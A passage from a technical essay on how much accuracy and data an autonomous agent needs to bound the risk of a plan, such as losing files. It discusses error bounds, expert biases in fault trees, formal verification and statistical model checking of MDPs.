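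A condition number of the kind Su and Rosenblum use can hide this because it compares absolute changes. Their other example is a protocol that a new device uses to pick a network address. The device sends up to four probes to check whether the address is taken, and a collision happens only if it is taken and all four probes go unanswered. They assume that the address is taken with probability 0.2 and that each probe or its reply is lost with probability 0.25, which makes the chance of a collision about 0.098%. Raising the loss rate to 0.253 adds only about 0.005 percentage points, but that is 5% more collisions from a 1.2% error in the loss rate. The relative error roughly quadruples because a collision requires four losses.

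Chatterjee proves a guarantee based on relative accuracy that holds however long the agent runs. If the model has exactly the right outcome sets and every probability is correct to within a factor of 1 + ε, the answer for a chain with n states is correct to within a factor of (1 + ε)^(2n). The transfer has three states: running, finished and corrupted. If its probabilities are all within 1% of their true values, the calculated risk is within about 6%, so a true risk of 1% would come out between 0.94% and 1.06%.

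With many states, even this guarantee becomes weak. In the random walk, the probabilities are wrong by only about 0.2%, but with 201 positions the bound allows the answer to be wrong by a factor of 2.2. (The actual factor is about 1.2.)

Chatterjee converts an absolute error into a relative one by dividing it by the smallest nonzero probability in the model. If that probability is 10^-6, as in the transfer, keeping the relative error within 1% requires an absolute error of no more than 10^-8. This is 500 times stricter than the 5 × 10^-6 that was enough for a 1,000-step job.

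The proof by Kearns and Singh shows why a fixed horizon removes the need for relative accuracy. They separate rare transitions, whose probability is at most some small β, from the rest. In a model with N states, the chance of taking any rare transition within T steps is at most βNT, so even a large relative error in these probabilities has little effect. For the other transitions, a small absolute error is also a small relative one. Without a fixed T, the argument about rare transitions fails, because an agent that runs for long enough may well take one.

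### When a tiny probability might be zero

The condition number and Chatterjee's guarantee both require the model and the real system to have the same supports. If the supports differ, the answer can change abruptly. When the transfer's corruption rate f is close to zero, a small increase in f raises the risk by about 1/g times as much, which is 10,000 times if g is 10^-4 and a billion times if g is 10^-9. If g is zero, the process never finishes, so the chance of ever corrupting the file is 0 when f is 0 and 1 when f is positive.

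Chatterjee uses a two-state chain to prove that such jumps can occur. Each step has a chance ε of taking the agent from the first state to the second. The agent eventually reaches the second state with probability 1 if ε is positive, however small, and with probability 0 if ε is zero.

Some mistakes about the support change the total risk only slightly. If the transfer finishes with probability 10^-4 per second, increasing the corruption rate from zero to 10^-12 per second raises the total risk from zero to only about 10^-8. The risk jumps only if there is a set of states that the agent can never leave under one model but can leave under the other.

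The jump also disappears over any fixed number of steps, where the bound Hε still applies. An agent that moves 1,000 files every night forever is certain to lose one eventually if its loss rate is one in a trillion per file, but will never lose one if the rate is zero. Over ten years, however, the risk at the one-in-a-trillion rate is only about four in a million. For most users, a safety claim that covers a long but fixed period would be more useful than one that covers all time.

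An agent that needs a guarantee without a time limit can't get it from data alone. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The coin eventually lands heads with probability 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails can show which is true. The agent therefore has to know already which outcomes are possible (the supports), or assume a minimum transition probability p_min for every outcome that can occur. So for questions about whether something ever happens, the agent generally needs a correct outcome set as well as accurate probabilities.

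### Accuracy in each state and accuracy on average

The bound Hε assumes that the model is within ε of the truth in every state. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is hard to achieve or even to check, since training minimises the average error over the states in the data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma that needs only an average distance, taken over the states that the agent's policy visits in the model rather than the states in the data. By the same reasoning, the error in a failure probability over H steps is at most H times this average distance.

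If the data came from a different policy, it may contain few of those states. The survey's version of the lemma for this case adds a term for how much the two policies differ.

Calibration is weaker than a small average distance, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, the earlier model gives every move a 0.001 chance of loss. In fact, the one move in ten that is between disks has a 0.01 chance and the rest have none, so the errors cancel out. The model's distance from the truth is 0.009 for moves between disks and 0.001 for the rest, which averages 0.0018. Over 1,000 moves the bound is 1.8, so it guarantees nothing.

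For a typical batch, with 100 moves between disks, the calculated risk of 63.2% happens to be close to the true risk of 63.4%. But the model's inaccuracy matters when the agent chooses which files to move with the quick action. Under a 1% limit, it allows itself ten quick moves and has no reason to prefer one file to another. If all ten are between disks, the true risk is 9.6%. If the model were accurate in each state, the agent could use "move" at no risk for all 900 files that stay on the same disk, and use the slow action only for the other 100.

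## Can experts list outcomes more reliably than they can estimate probabilities?

In well-specified software, an expert can often list every outcome of an action but have no idea how likely each one is. Elsewhere, experts tend to overlook outcomes and be overconfident about probabilities, and counting how often something fails can be easier than listing all the ways it could fail.

### The planning dispute of the 1990s

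In the early 1990s, several AI planners could handle actions with more than one outcome but couldn't represent how likely each outcome was. Goldman and Boddy (2013) name CNLP, Cassandra and their own PLINTH in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, which dates from 1994. Such a planner builds a *conditional plan*, a tree that branches wherever an action has several outcomes, and must find a way to the goal on every branch. The usual reason for leaving out probabilities, which Nau also gives, is that accurate ones often aren't available.

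Goldman and Boddy argued that probabilities would simplify the planner's work, even though they complicate the model. The user chooses a small number ε, and the planner looks for a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. It multiplies the probabilities along each branch, works on the most likely unfinished branch first, and can stop once the probabilities of the finished branches total at least 1 − ε.

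Suppose the file agent tries "copy, verify, delete" once on each of ten files, and each combination of successes and failures needs its own follow-up. The tree then has 2^10 = 1,024 branches. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99, the branch with no failures and the ten branches with one failure have a total probability of 99.6%. With ε = 0.01, the planner can ignore the other 1,013 branches.

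If attempts really fail 2% of the time, the same 11 branches are still the most likely, but they cover only 98.4% of the probability. So rough probabilities are good enough to decide which branches to plan, but not to promise a 99% chance of success.

Multiplying along a branch also assumes that the outcomes are independent. In Goldman and Boddy's example, a skier can try the roads to two resorts. A blizzard occurs with probability 0.1, and each road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so each is closed about 9.1% of the time. A planner that treats the roads as independent calculates a 0.8% chance that both are closed. Because this is below ε = 0.01, it accepts a plan that needs only one road to be open. The true chance that both are closed is 8.1%, because a blizzard usually closes both.

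Goldman and Boddy handle such dependencies by building a model of them alongside the plan, so someone has to supply more probabilities. A planner that uses only outcome sets doesn't need them, because its tree already has a branch where both roads are closed. It must find a plan for that branch too, such as flying to Switzerland to ski instead.

In the 1996 paper *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models*, Atkins, Durfee and Shin (2013) wanted probabilities for a more practical reason. Their control system, CIRCA (the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture), flew a simulated aircraft. Its planner looked for states from which some event could cause a failure, and scheduled an action to prevent each failure in time. Sometimes no schedule could meet all the deadlines. With probabilities, the planner could drop the least likely states, along with any actions needed only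 for them. If the aircraft entered a dropped state anyway, CIRCA would detect this and make a new plan, which would help only if there was enough time.

Their example of a state to drop is one where the aircraft has flown into a tornado. The effects would be difficult even to list, because the aircraft could lose any of its parts and end up at any altitude, pointing in any direction. The probability is easier to estimate, at least roughly, than the effects are to list, because flying into a tornado is clearly rare.

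For more ordinary events, the probabilities took a lot of work because the user had to specify how likely every event was as a function of time, for each set of conditions. Atkins and colleagues kept their test models simple, and remark that otherwise "we would probably still be building our knowledge base".

### Do experts notice a missing outcome?

The case for outcome sets assumes that experts can at least say what might happen. *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested whether people notice when a list of problems is incomplete. The study used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts possible problems into categories. The tree had six categories of reasons a car might fail to start, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems".

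*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. One group of 93 students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups each saw a version missing three categories. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

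People who noticed the omissions should have added the missing categories' share to "all other problems". They added some of it, but far too little:

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing categories | "All other" in the full tree | What it should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
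| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The two groups of students moved about 16% and 28% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the mechanics moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two and a half times as much as the students who saw the same shortened tree. But the groups were small (only 13 mechanics saw the full tree), and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

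In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This is the more dangerous mistake for anyone building a world model, because leaving out a cause of failure makes the whole system seem safer.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the same bias in managers from the hospitality industry in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then tested three explanations for it:

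- Availability: people give too little weight to causes that don't come to mind easily, and a missing category does nothing to remind them.
- Ambiguity: a cause may fit more than one category. For example, someone might count a corroded cable under "battery" when "starting system" is missing.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

They varied how credible the tree's cover story was. They also had people think of causes and sort them into categories, in separate tasks. Availability was a broad problem and ambiguity added to it, but credibility explained none of the bias. This suggests that warning experts not to trust a list won't help much, but prompting them to think of more causes might. The prompts may not need to be detailed. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged a category's share about the same whether it was only mentioned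 or shown with all its details.

The experiments don't quite test a modeller's task, because participants estimated the probability of whatever was missing from someone else's list instead of writing their own. An engineer with time and colleagues might write a much better list than the one the mechanics saw. But experts have also missed important outcomes when designing real systems. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together.

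### How good are experts' probabilities?

Suppose you ask people for a range that has a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, such as a failure rate. If they are calibrated, the true value will lie outside the range 2% of the time. In the experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, which covered many groups of people and kinds of question, it lay outside 20% to 50% of the time.

Specialists can do badly in their own field too. In a 1976 study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. All seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the engineers' errors independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time. But all seven were judging the same embankment and may have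 made the same mistake, so this is weaker evidence than seven independent misses.

People are especially overconfident when they claim to be nearly certain, and many safety claims involve near certainty. In one experiment, 66 people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. At odds of 3 to 1 they were right 71% of the time, close to the 75% those odds imply. At 1,000 to 1 they were right only 81% of the time, and at a million to one or more, 90%. If a model gives "move" a 0.001 chance of losing a file, that is equivalent to odds of 999 to 1 that the file survives. The participants weren't experts, but their results are a reason to distrust any such figure that comes from judgement alone.

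The wording of a question can also change people's estimates. When Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die, the average answer was 393. They told others that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000.

People usually knew which causes of death were the most and least common. A ranking like that is enough for a planner such as Goldman and Boddy's to choose which branch to work on next, but not enough to put a numerical bound on the risk.

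None of this measures lists and probabilities on a common scale, so it doesn't settle whether experts are better at listing outcomes or estimating their probabilities. But an expert who overlooks a cause of failure will usually get the probability of failure wrong too. The nuclear critic John Holdren argued in 1976 that the chance of a serious error in a reactor's safety analysis was large enough to make the tiny calculated risk meaningless. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it missed something that makes the risk one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, ten of which come from the possible omission.

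### Proofs that exclude an outcome

An expert can easily write a complete list of outcomes if the list can be vague. After any action on a file, the old folder either contains an intact copy or doesn't, and the same is true of the new folder. These four combinations cover everything that could happen, but a planner that has to allow for all four can't prove that the file is safe. The outcome set for "copy, verify, delete" is useful because it excludes the combination with no intact copy in either folder, so the expert's main job is to justify what the list leaves out.

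Experts can sometimes list outcomes reliably in software. A program acts on its surroundings through a limited set of calls with specified results, and an engineer can go through them one by one. For some programs, engineers can even prove mathematically that an outcome can't occur. Such proofs used to take experts years, but with AI they take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

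The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, from 239 of the entry points these tests use, the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

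For this kind of security problem, a probability would be a poor substitute for a proof. If one input in 10^20 crashes a program, testers will probably never see the crash, but an attacker who finds that input can cause it every time.

The proofs apply only to a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, and to the chosen entry points. They don't cover larger inputs, a faulty memory chip, or an application that uses the library in some other way. The absence of crashes also doesn't mean that the results are right, since a file-copying program could meet this standard and still put every file in the wrong folder.

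Some of these limits are already easing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a computer-checked proof that covers the behaviour of a Linux process from start to finish as it runs one program compiled for x86 processors. x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V processors but far more widely used. Like the proofs for the 123 libraries, this one is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

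A proof still depends on someone choosing the right model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that choosing the model and writing the specification are becoming the hard part as proofs get easier to produce. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model write a formal version of one of the company's software toolkits, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

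The file agent could have the same problem. Suppose an engineer proves that "copy, verify, delete" never loses a file, but uses a model of the file system that leaves out links. The agent can still lose files because of links. With a proof, the engineer doesn't have to think of everything the program might do, but still has to think of including links in the model.

### Closed and open systems

In a closed system, where an expert can specify both the program and its surroundings, listing outcomes is usually easier than estimating their probabilities. An engineer can read the code for "copy, verify, delete", add a check for links, make sure that no other program can change the files halfway through, and then rule out a loss. The engineer can't tell from the code how often a copy will fail, because that depends on the user's disks and network. The main exception is randomness that the designer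 added on purpose. If a program picks one of ten servers at random, anyone who reads the code can see both the ten outcomes and their probabilities.

In an open system, experts often can't make a useful list of outcomes, but they may be able to estimate the probability of a broad kind of failure from records. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled. That figure includes failures from causes that no engineer had thought of, so an insurer could use it without a fault tree. To prove that a dam can't fail, an engineer would have to rule out every one of those causes. However, the figure is a guide only to dams like those in the records. For a new kind of system or a very rare failure, there may be too little data for either a list or a rate.

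A model with probabilities can also include an "anything else" outcome and count it as a failure. If a planner without probabilities added this outcome to every set, it would find no safe actions. With a probability of one in a million per step, the outcome adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a 1,000-step job. But someone has to choose that probability, and people underestimated this category in the fault-tree experiments. Students who saw a shortened tree would have had to roughly triple their estimate for "all other problems" to be correct, and mechanics would have had to double theirs.

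## How much data does it take to learn a set of outcomes or a distribution?

An agent needs fewer trials to see every outcome of an action than to estimate how likely each one is. The difference can be very large for common outcomes, but it is only a constant factor for rare ones, because in both cases most of the trials are needed just to observe the rare outcome. A set of outcomes learned from data may be incomplete, so any guarantee based on it holds only with some probability.

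### Seeing every outcome at least once

Suppose the file agent doesn't know what "move" can do, and finds out by trying it on n disposable files. The trials are independent, and every possible outcome has a probability of at least p_min. The chance that a particular outcome never appears is then at most (1 − p_min)^n, which is less than e^(−n × p_min). With k possible outcomes, the chance that the agent misses at least one of them is at most k times that. To keep it below δ, the agent needs

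n ≥ ln(k/δ)/p_min.

With three outcomes, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4,100 trials.

The formula treats all three outcomes as equally rare. In the example only a loss is that rare, so about 3,000 trials would be enough, but the agent can't know this in advance. If it doesn't know k either, it can use 1/p_min instead, since at most 1,000 outcomes can each have a probability of at least 0.001. That raises the requirement to about 9,900 trials. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) makes the same substitution.

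The number of trials needed grows slowly with confidence, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence roughly doubles the number of trials, to 8,000, whereas allowing for outcomes ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. To be 95% confident that it has missed nothing across 1,000 different actions, an agent needs about 11,000 trials of each, or 11 million in total. That is less than three times as many trials per action as it would need for a single action at the same confidence.

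### Estimating a rate

Now suppose the agent wants to know the loss rate, which is really 0.001, to within 0.0005 at 95% confidence. *Hoeffding's inequality* is a standard bound on how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. For an error of at most ε, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

which here is about 7.4 million trials.

Most of those trials are unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible rate, including 1/2, where results vary most from trial to trial. The variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a rate of 1/2 but only about 0.001 at a rate of 0.001. A calculation that uses the actual variance gives

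n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/ε²,

or about 15,000 trials. This is an approximation, and the agent would have to guess p before it could use the formula. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every rate that would make the observed number of losses reasonably likely, and its stated confidence holds for any true rate and any number of trials. If losses turn up at the expected rate, its upper end comes within 0.0005 of the truth after about 23,000 trials. Meggendorfer and colleagues compared several such intervals and found that this one was the narrower of the two best when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

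The table compares the two tasks for a single outcome at 95% confidence, using the variance formula for the estimates.

| Probability of the outcome | Trials to see it once | Trials to estimate it to within half its value | Trials to estimate it to within 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 3.8 million |
| 0.1 | 29 | 140 | 1.4 million |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

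For a rare outcome with probability p, the agent needs about 3/p trials to see it once and about 15/p to estimate p to within half its value. Both numbers are proportional to 1/p, so this estimate takes about five times as many trials as seeing the outcome once, however rare it is. But estimating p to within 10% takes about 384/p trials, or 128 times as many as seeing the outcome once.

If the agent instead needs the same absolute accuracy for every outcome, common outcomes take the most trials. In five trials, it can discover an outcome that has a probability of 1/2, but it needs millions to estimate that probability to within 0.0005.

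### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the agent tries n moves and none of them loses a file. If the loss rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So the agent can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It reverses the earlier calculation. About 3,000 trials are enough to reveal an outcome with probability 0.001, so 3,000 trials without a loss are evidence against a loss rate that high.

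An agent that has watched 200 moves without a loss can therefore claim only that the loss rate is below 1.5%. At that rate, a 1,000-file job would almost certainly lose at least one file. To show with 95% confidence that the job has at most a 1% chance of losing any file, the agent would need about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial lost a file, the agent would need about 470,000 trials in total. Running 300,000 tests to move 1,000 files is impractical, so the agent should use "copy, verify, delete" if an engineer can rule out a loss by reading the code.

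The rule of three covers one kind of failure that the agent has thought of. The *missing mass* covers everything it hasn't seen: it is the total probability of all the outcomes absent from the data. An outcome with probability p adds p to the missing mass if it never appeared, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. On average, it therefore contributes

p(1 − p)^n ≤ p × e^(−np) ≤ 1/(en),

where e is about 2.718. The last step holds because p × e^(−np) is largest when p = 1/n. Much rarer outcomes probably won't appear, but they have little probability to contribute. Much more common ones have almost certainly appeared already. With k possible outcomes, the expected missing mass is at most k/(en).

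This bound doesn't depend on p_min. After 1,000 trials of an action with three possible outcomes, the expected missing mass is at most 0.0011, whatever the probabilities are. (For "move" it is really about 0.0004, nearly all of it from the chance that the agent hasn't yet seen a loss.)

If the agent doesn't know k, it can estimate the missing mass with the *Good–Turing estimate*, which is the share of trials whose outcome occurred only once. For example, if four outcomes each occurred once in 10,000 trials, the estimate is 0.0004. Each of those four trials would have produced a new outcome if it had come last, so their share estimates the chance that the next trial will produce one. The missing mass can be positive even when the estimate is zero, as the rule of three shows.

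Suppose the agent builds its outcome sets from the outcomes it has seen, and proves that a plan loses no files. The proof holds as long as every outcome during the job was already in the data. Over H actions, the chance of a new outcome is at most H times the expected missing mass, or Hk/(en). For 1,000 actions with three possible outcomes each, about 110,000 trials bring this down to 1%. The agent has then shown that the plan loses a file with probability at most 1%, averaged over the data it might have collected. This guarantee is probabilistic even though the agent's model contains no probabilities. It also requires the files in the job to be like the files in the trials. If all the trial moves stayed on one disk, the agent has learned little about moves between disks.

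### The smallest probability is an assumption

Researchers who verify systems with unknown probabilities distinguish two starting points. In the *grey-box* setting, the agent knows the support of each action (which outcomes are possible) but not how likely each outcome is. Ashok and colleagues require only that the agent know how many outcomes each action has, so it can stop looking once it has seen that many. In the *black-box* setting, the agent knows only p_min, not the support.

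A black-box agent can turn its problem into a grey-box one by inferring the supports, either by trying each action as often as the formula above requires or by using a method that Kueffner and colleagues describe. In their method, the agent calculates a lower bound on the probability of each outcome it has seen. Once the bounds add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, too small for another outcome. They suggest, for example, allocating half of the permitted error to this step and the rest to estimating the probabilities.

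This second test can take many more trials than the counting formula. For example, "copy, verify, delete" works 99% of the time and otherwise leaves the file where it is. If p_min is 0.001, the two lower bounds must each be within about 0.0005 of the true probability, which takes well over 100,000 trials, compared with at most 9,900 for the counting formula.

Data alone can't support a guarantee with no time limit, as with the coin that might never land heads. The agent also needs the supports or a p_min. Suppose a procedure declares endless moving safe after a million moves without a loss. If the true loss rate is one in a billion, a million moves will pass without a loss with probability 99.9%, so the procedure will almost always be wrong. With more data, the procedure would still fail at a smaller loss rate, whereas a p_min rules out any nonzero rate below it in advance.

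The agent can't learn p_min from the same data, since a million trials can't rule out an outcome that occurs once in a billion. If someone supplies a p_min that is too high, the stated confidence no longer holds. Suppose the agent assumes 0.001 but the real loss rate is 0.00001. After 4,100 trials, there is a 96% chance that it has seen no losses. It would then leave "lost" out of its model while reporting 95% confidence that its outcome set is complete.

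Researchers disagree about whether it is more reasonable to assume a p_min or a known support. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022) assume a p_min in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, and they consider this a light assumption compared with knowing every possible transition. Ashok and colleagues give chemical reactions as an example where scientists typically know bounds on the rates. Kueffner and colleagues also cite the opposite view, that a lower bound is hard to justify when the probabilities are error rates, while the list of possible transitions may be known. The file agent is in that position, because nothing in the code shows that every possible fault happens at least once per 1,000 copies on average.

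### Learning the risk for a whole system

An agent usually wants to know how likely a plan is to succeed, rather than the probability of each separate outcome. Ashok and colleagues developed what they describe as the first practical algorithm for learning this in an unknown MDP with no time limit. The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value lies in the interval that the algorithm returns. The algorithm works as follows:

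1. Simulate runs from the starting state, and count how often each action leads to each next state.
2. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound on the probability of each transition.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest possible chance of reaching the goal. Any probability not covered by the lower bounds counts as certain failure for the lowest and certain success for the highest.
4. If the two are too far apart, simulate more runs, using the actions that currently look best.

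In one of their examples, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. Suppose the first five trials give one success and four dead ends. With a permitted error of 10%, the Hoeffding margin is 0.48, so the probability of a dead end is at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of success is at most 0.68. This bound is loose, but it is available after five trials, while an earlier algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

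When a run seems to loop, a black-box agent also has to work out whether it is stuck for good or just hasn't found the exit. Before concluding that there is no exit, it has to try each action in the loop ln(δ)/ln(1 − p_min) times, which is essentially the requirement for seeing an outcome once. A grey-box agent that has already seen all the outcomes can skip this.

Ashok and colleagues ran both versions for 30 minutes on 16 benchmark models. The final interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of them in the grey-box version, where the number of outcomes is known. With only p_min, it was narrower than 0.1 on six, and on five it still ran from 0 to 1, meaning the algorithm had learned nothing. One of those five was the "dining philosophers", a standard puzzle about processes that share resources, and the grey-box version solved it exactly. So knowing how many outcomes each action has can save a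 great deal of data, even for an agent that needs a probability.

The agent may also struggle to reach the states where it needs data. In these simulations, every run begins in the starting state. If the background mover leaves a file in the temporary folder 10% of the time, the file agent has to hand over about 41,000 files to get 4,100 trials of fetching one from there. An agent that learns only from old logs can't collect more trials, so its accuracy is limited by the data in those logs.

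Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the data needed partly by estimating fewer probabilities. An action with one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one estimate, because the other probability follows from it. If a state can be entered only by one action from one other state, the agent can treat entering and leaving it as a single step, which leaves one fewer probability to estimate. Together with narrower intervals, these changes reduced the number of samples needed to learn every probability in a model by a factor of 1.75 on average. The intervals alone contributed a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.4, because this comparison assumes the worst case, where an outcome has a probability of 1/2. The gain for a rare loss would be far larger, as the drop from 7.4 million trials to about 23,000 illustrates.

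The savings were also larger for questions about one particular goal, because many probabilities don't affect the answer. Across nine such questions, the number of samples needed fell by a factor of 2 to 134. The largest saving was in a model of a protocol for choosing network addresses, where 455 samples gave at least the precision that had previously required 61,140.

### Looking at the data too often

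Algorithms of this kind check their results repeatedly and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues found in June 2026 that most of the earlier methods did this incorrectly, including the one by Agarwal and colleagues. Each check used the whole permitted error δ, as if it were the only check. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong each time the agent calculates it, so the chance that at least one of many intervals is wrong can be much higher than 5%. For ten checks on separate data, it is about 40%.

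Checks on a growing set of data overlap, so errors accumulate more slowly than they would on separate data, but they still accumulate. After t trials, an ordinary interval is roughly a constant divided by √t wide. The error in the observed average shrinks at nearly the same rate, but occasionally it is larger than usual by a factor that grows with √(ln ln t). This factor grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so if the agent keeps checking forever, the interval will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1.

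This invalidates the proofs, but the published results may still be correct. Kueffner and colleagues couldn't find a case where the implementations based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably failed, because that bound is so loose. They cite earlier work showing that, with the tighter Clopper–Pearson interval, repeated checking does break the guarantee for some settings.

Ashok and colleagues had avoided the problem in theory by dividing up the permitted error. Their first check may use δ/2, the next δ/4 and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. According to Kueffner and colleagues, however, the original code had a bug and didn't divide the error properly. The method also widens the intervals, since after ten checks the next one has less than a thousandth of δ to use.

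Kueffner and colleagues use *confidence sequences* instead. A confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain the true value. The agent can therefore check as often as it likes. One way to build one is to imagine a gambler betting against a candidate value. To test a loss rate of 0.01, the gambler starts with $1 and bets at odds that would be fair if that rate were correct. If it is correct, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. So if the gambler reaches $20, the agent can reject 0.01 with 95% confidence.

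If the gambler bets as though the rate were 0.001, each clean move multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, so the money reaches $20 after about 330 clean moves. An agent that chose its sample size in advance and checked only once would need 299, so checking after every move requires only about 30 more here. In practice the agent doesn't know which rate the gambler should assume, so one of the methods uses the average of the results so far.

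In tests on standard MDPs with known supports, Kueffner and colleagues report needing 50 times fewer samples on average than their own corrected version of the 2019 algorithm, the earlier state of the art. That figure uses whichever method did best on each model. The best single method needed 1.3 times as many samples as that, so an agent that always used it would need about 38 times fewer samples than the corrected 2019 algorithm. Much of the gain doesn't require confidence sequences. A version of the old approach with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which also divided δ less steeply between checks, needed 5.9 times as many samples as the best method.

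All of these algorithms produce a range for each probability, and a planner can use these ranges directly by treating the model as an interval MDP.

### Learning actions that are safe to use

So far the agent has learned about each action in each state separately. But 1,000 files, each in the old folder, in the new one or nowhere, have 3^1000 possible states, which is too many to learn about separately. Planners usually describe an action more compactly by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can use it, and its *effects*, the facts it changes.

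Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, show how to learn such a description from records of successful runs, without trying an action that might fail. Their method assumes that actions are *deterministic*, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the records show the whole state. It treats a fact as a precondition of an action if the fact held every time someone used that action. It lists only the changes shown in the records as effects.

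Suppose that in every recorded copy the backup drive was on and a log file was open. The agent will then copy files only when both are true. If a later record shows a successful copy with the log file closed, the agent drops the log file condition. Copying might also switch the backup drive on, but the records wouldn't show this effect if the drive was always on already. Missing it does no harm, because the learned model allows copying only when the drive is on, and it correctly predicts that the drive will stay on.

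Stern and Juba prove that any plan made with the learned model will work in the real system. Unlike the guarantees above, this holds with certainty and for any amount of data. With no data, the agent simply has no actions that it may use. More data makes the agent more useful, not safer. For A actions and X state variables with at most d values each, the number of recorded runs that is enough is

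m ≥ (2 ln d × A/ε) × (X + log₂(2A/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent can then solve all but a fraction ε of solvable problems like those in the records. For 10 actions, 20 yes-or-no variables and ε = δ = 0.05, about 7,900 runs are enough.

The certainty comes from assuming that actions are deterministic. Under that assumption, p_min is 1, so a single trial reveals the only possible outcome. If a copy can fail once in 1,000 attempts, the proof no longer applies.

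In practice, the number of runs needed can be much smaller than the formula gives. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extend the method to actions that work the same way on different objects, so a record of copying one file also teaches the agent about copying others. Their bound on the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of objects. On 12 benchmark problems from a planning competition, their algorithm recovered the true model from at most two runs. They also prove that no model that is provably safe given the same data could allow more plans than theirs.

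Such a cautious model may reject a plan that would have worked. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, therefore also learn an optimistic model, which allows every action that the data doesn't rule out. A plan in the cautious model is certain to work, and if the optimistic model contains no plan, none exists. Failed attempts help because they show where an action can't be used. With enough examples, the two models become the same.

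When outcomes depend on chance, the guarantee is weaker. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) learn an interval for each transition probability, and with high probability the intervals contain the true values. They prove that an agent using the learned model can reach its goals at least nearly as often as the policies that produced the data. This is a useful standard if those policies were careful, but if they sometimes lost files, the agent may lose files too.

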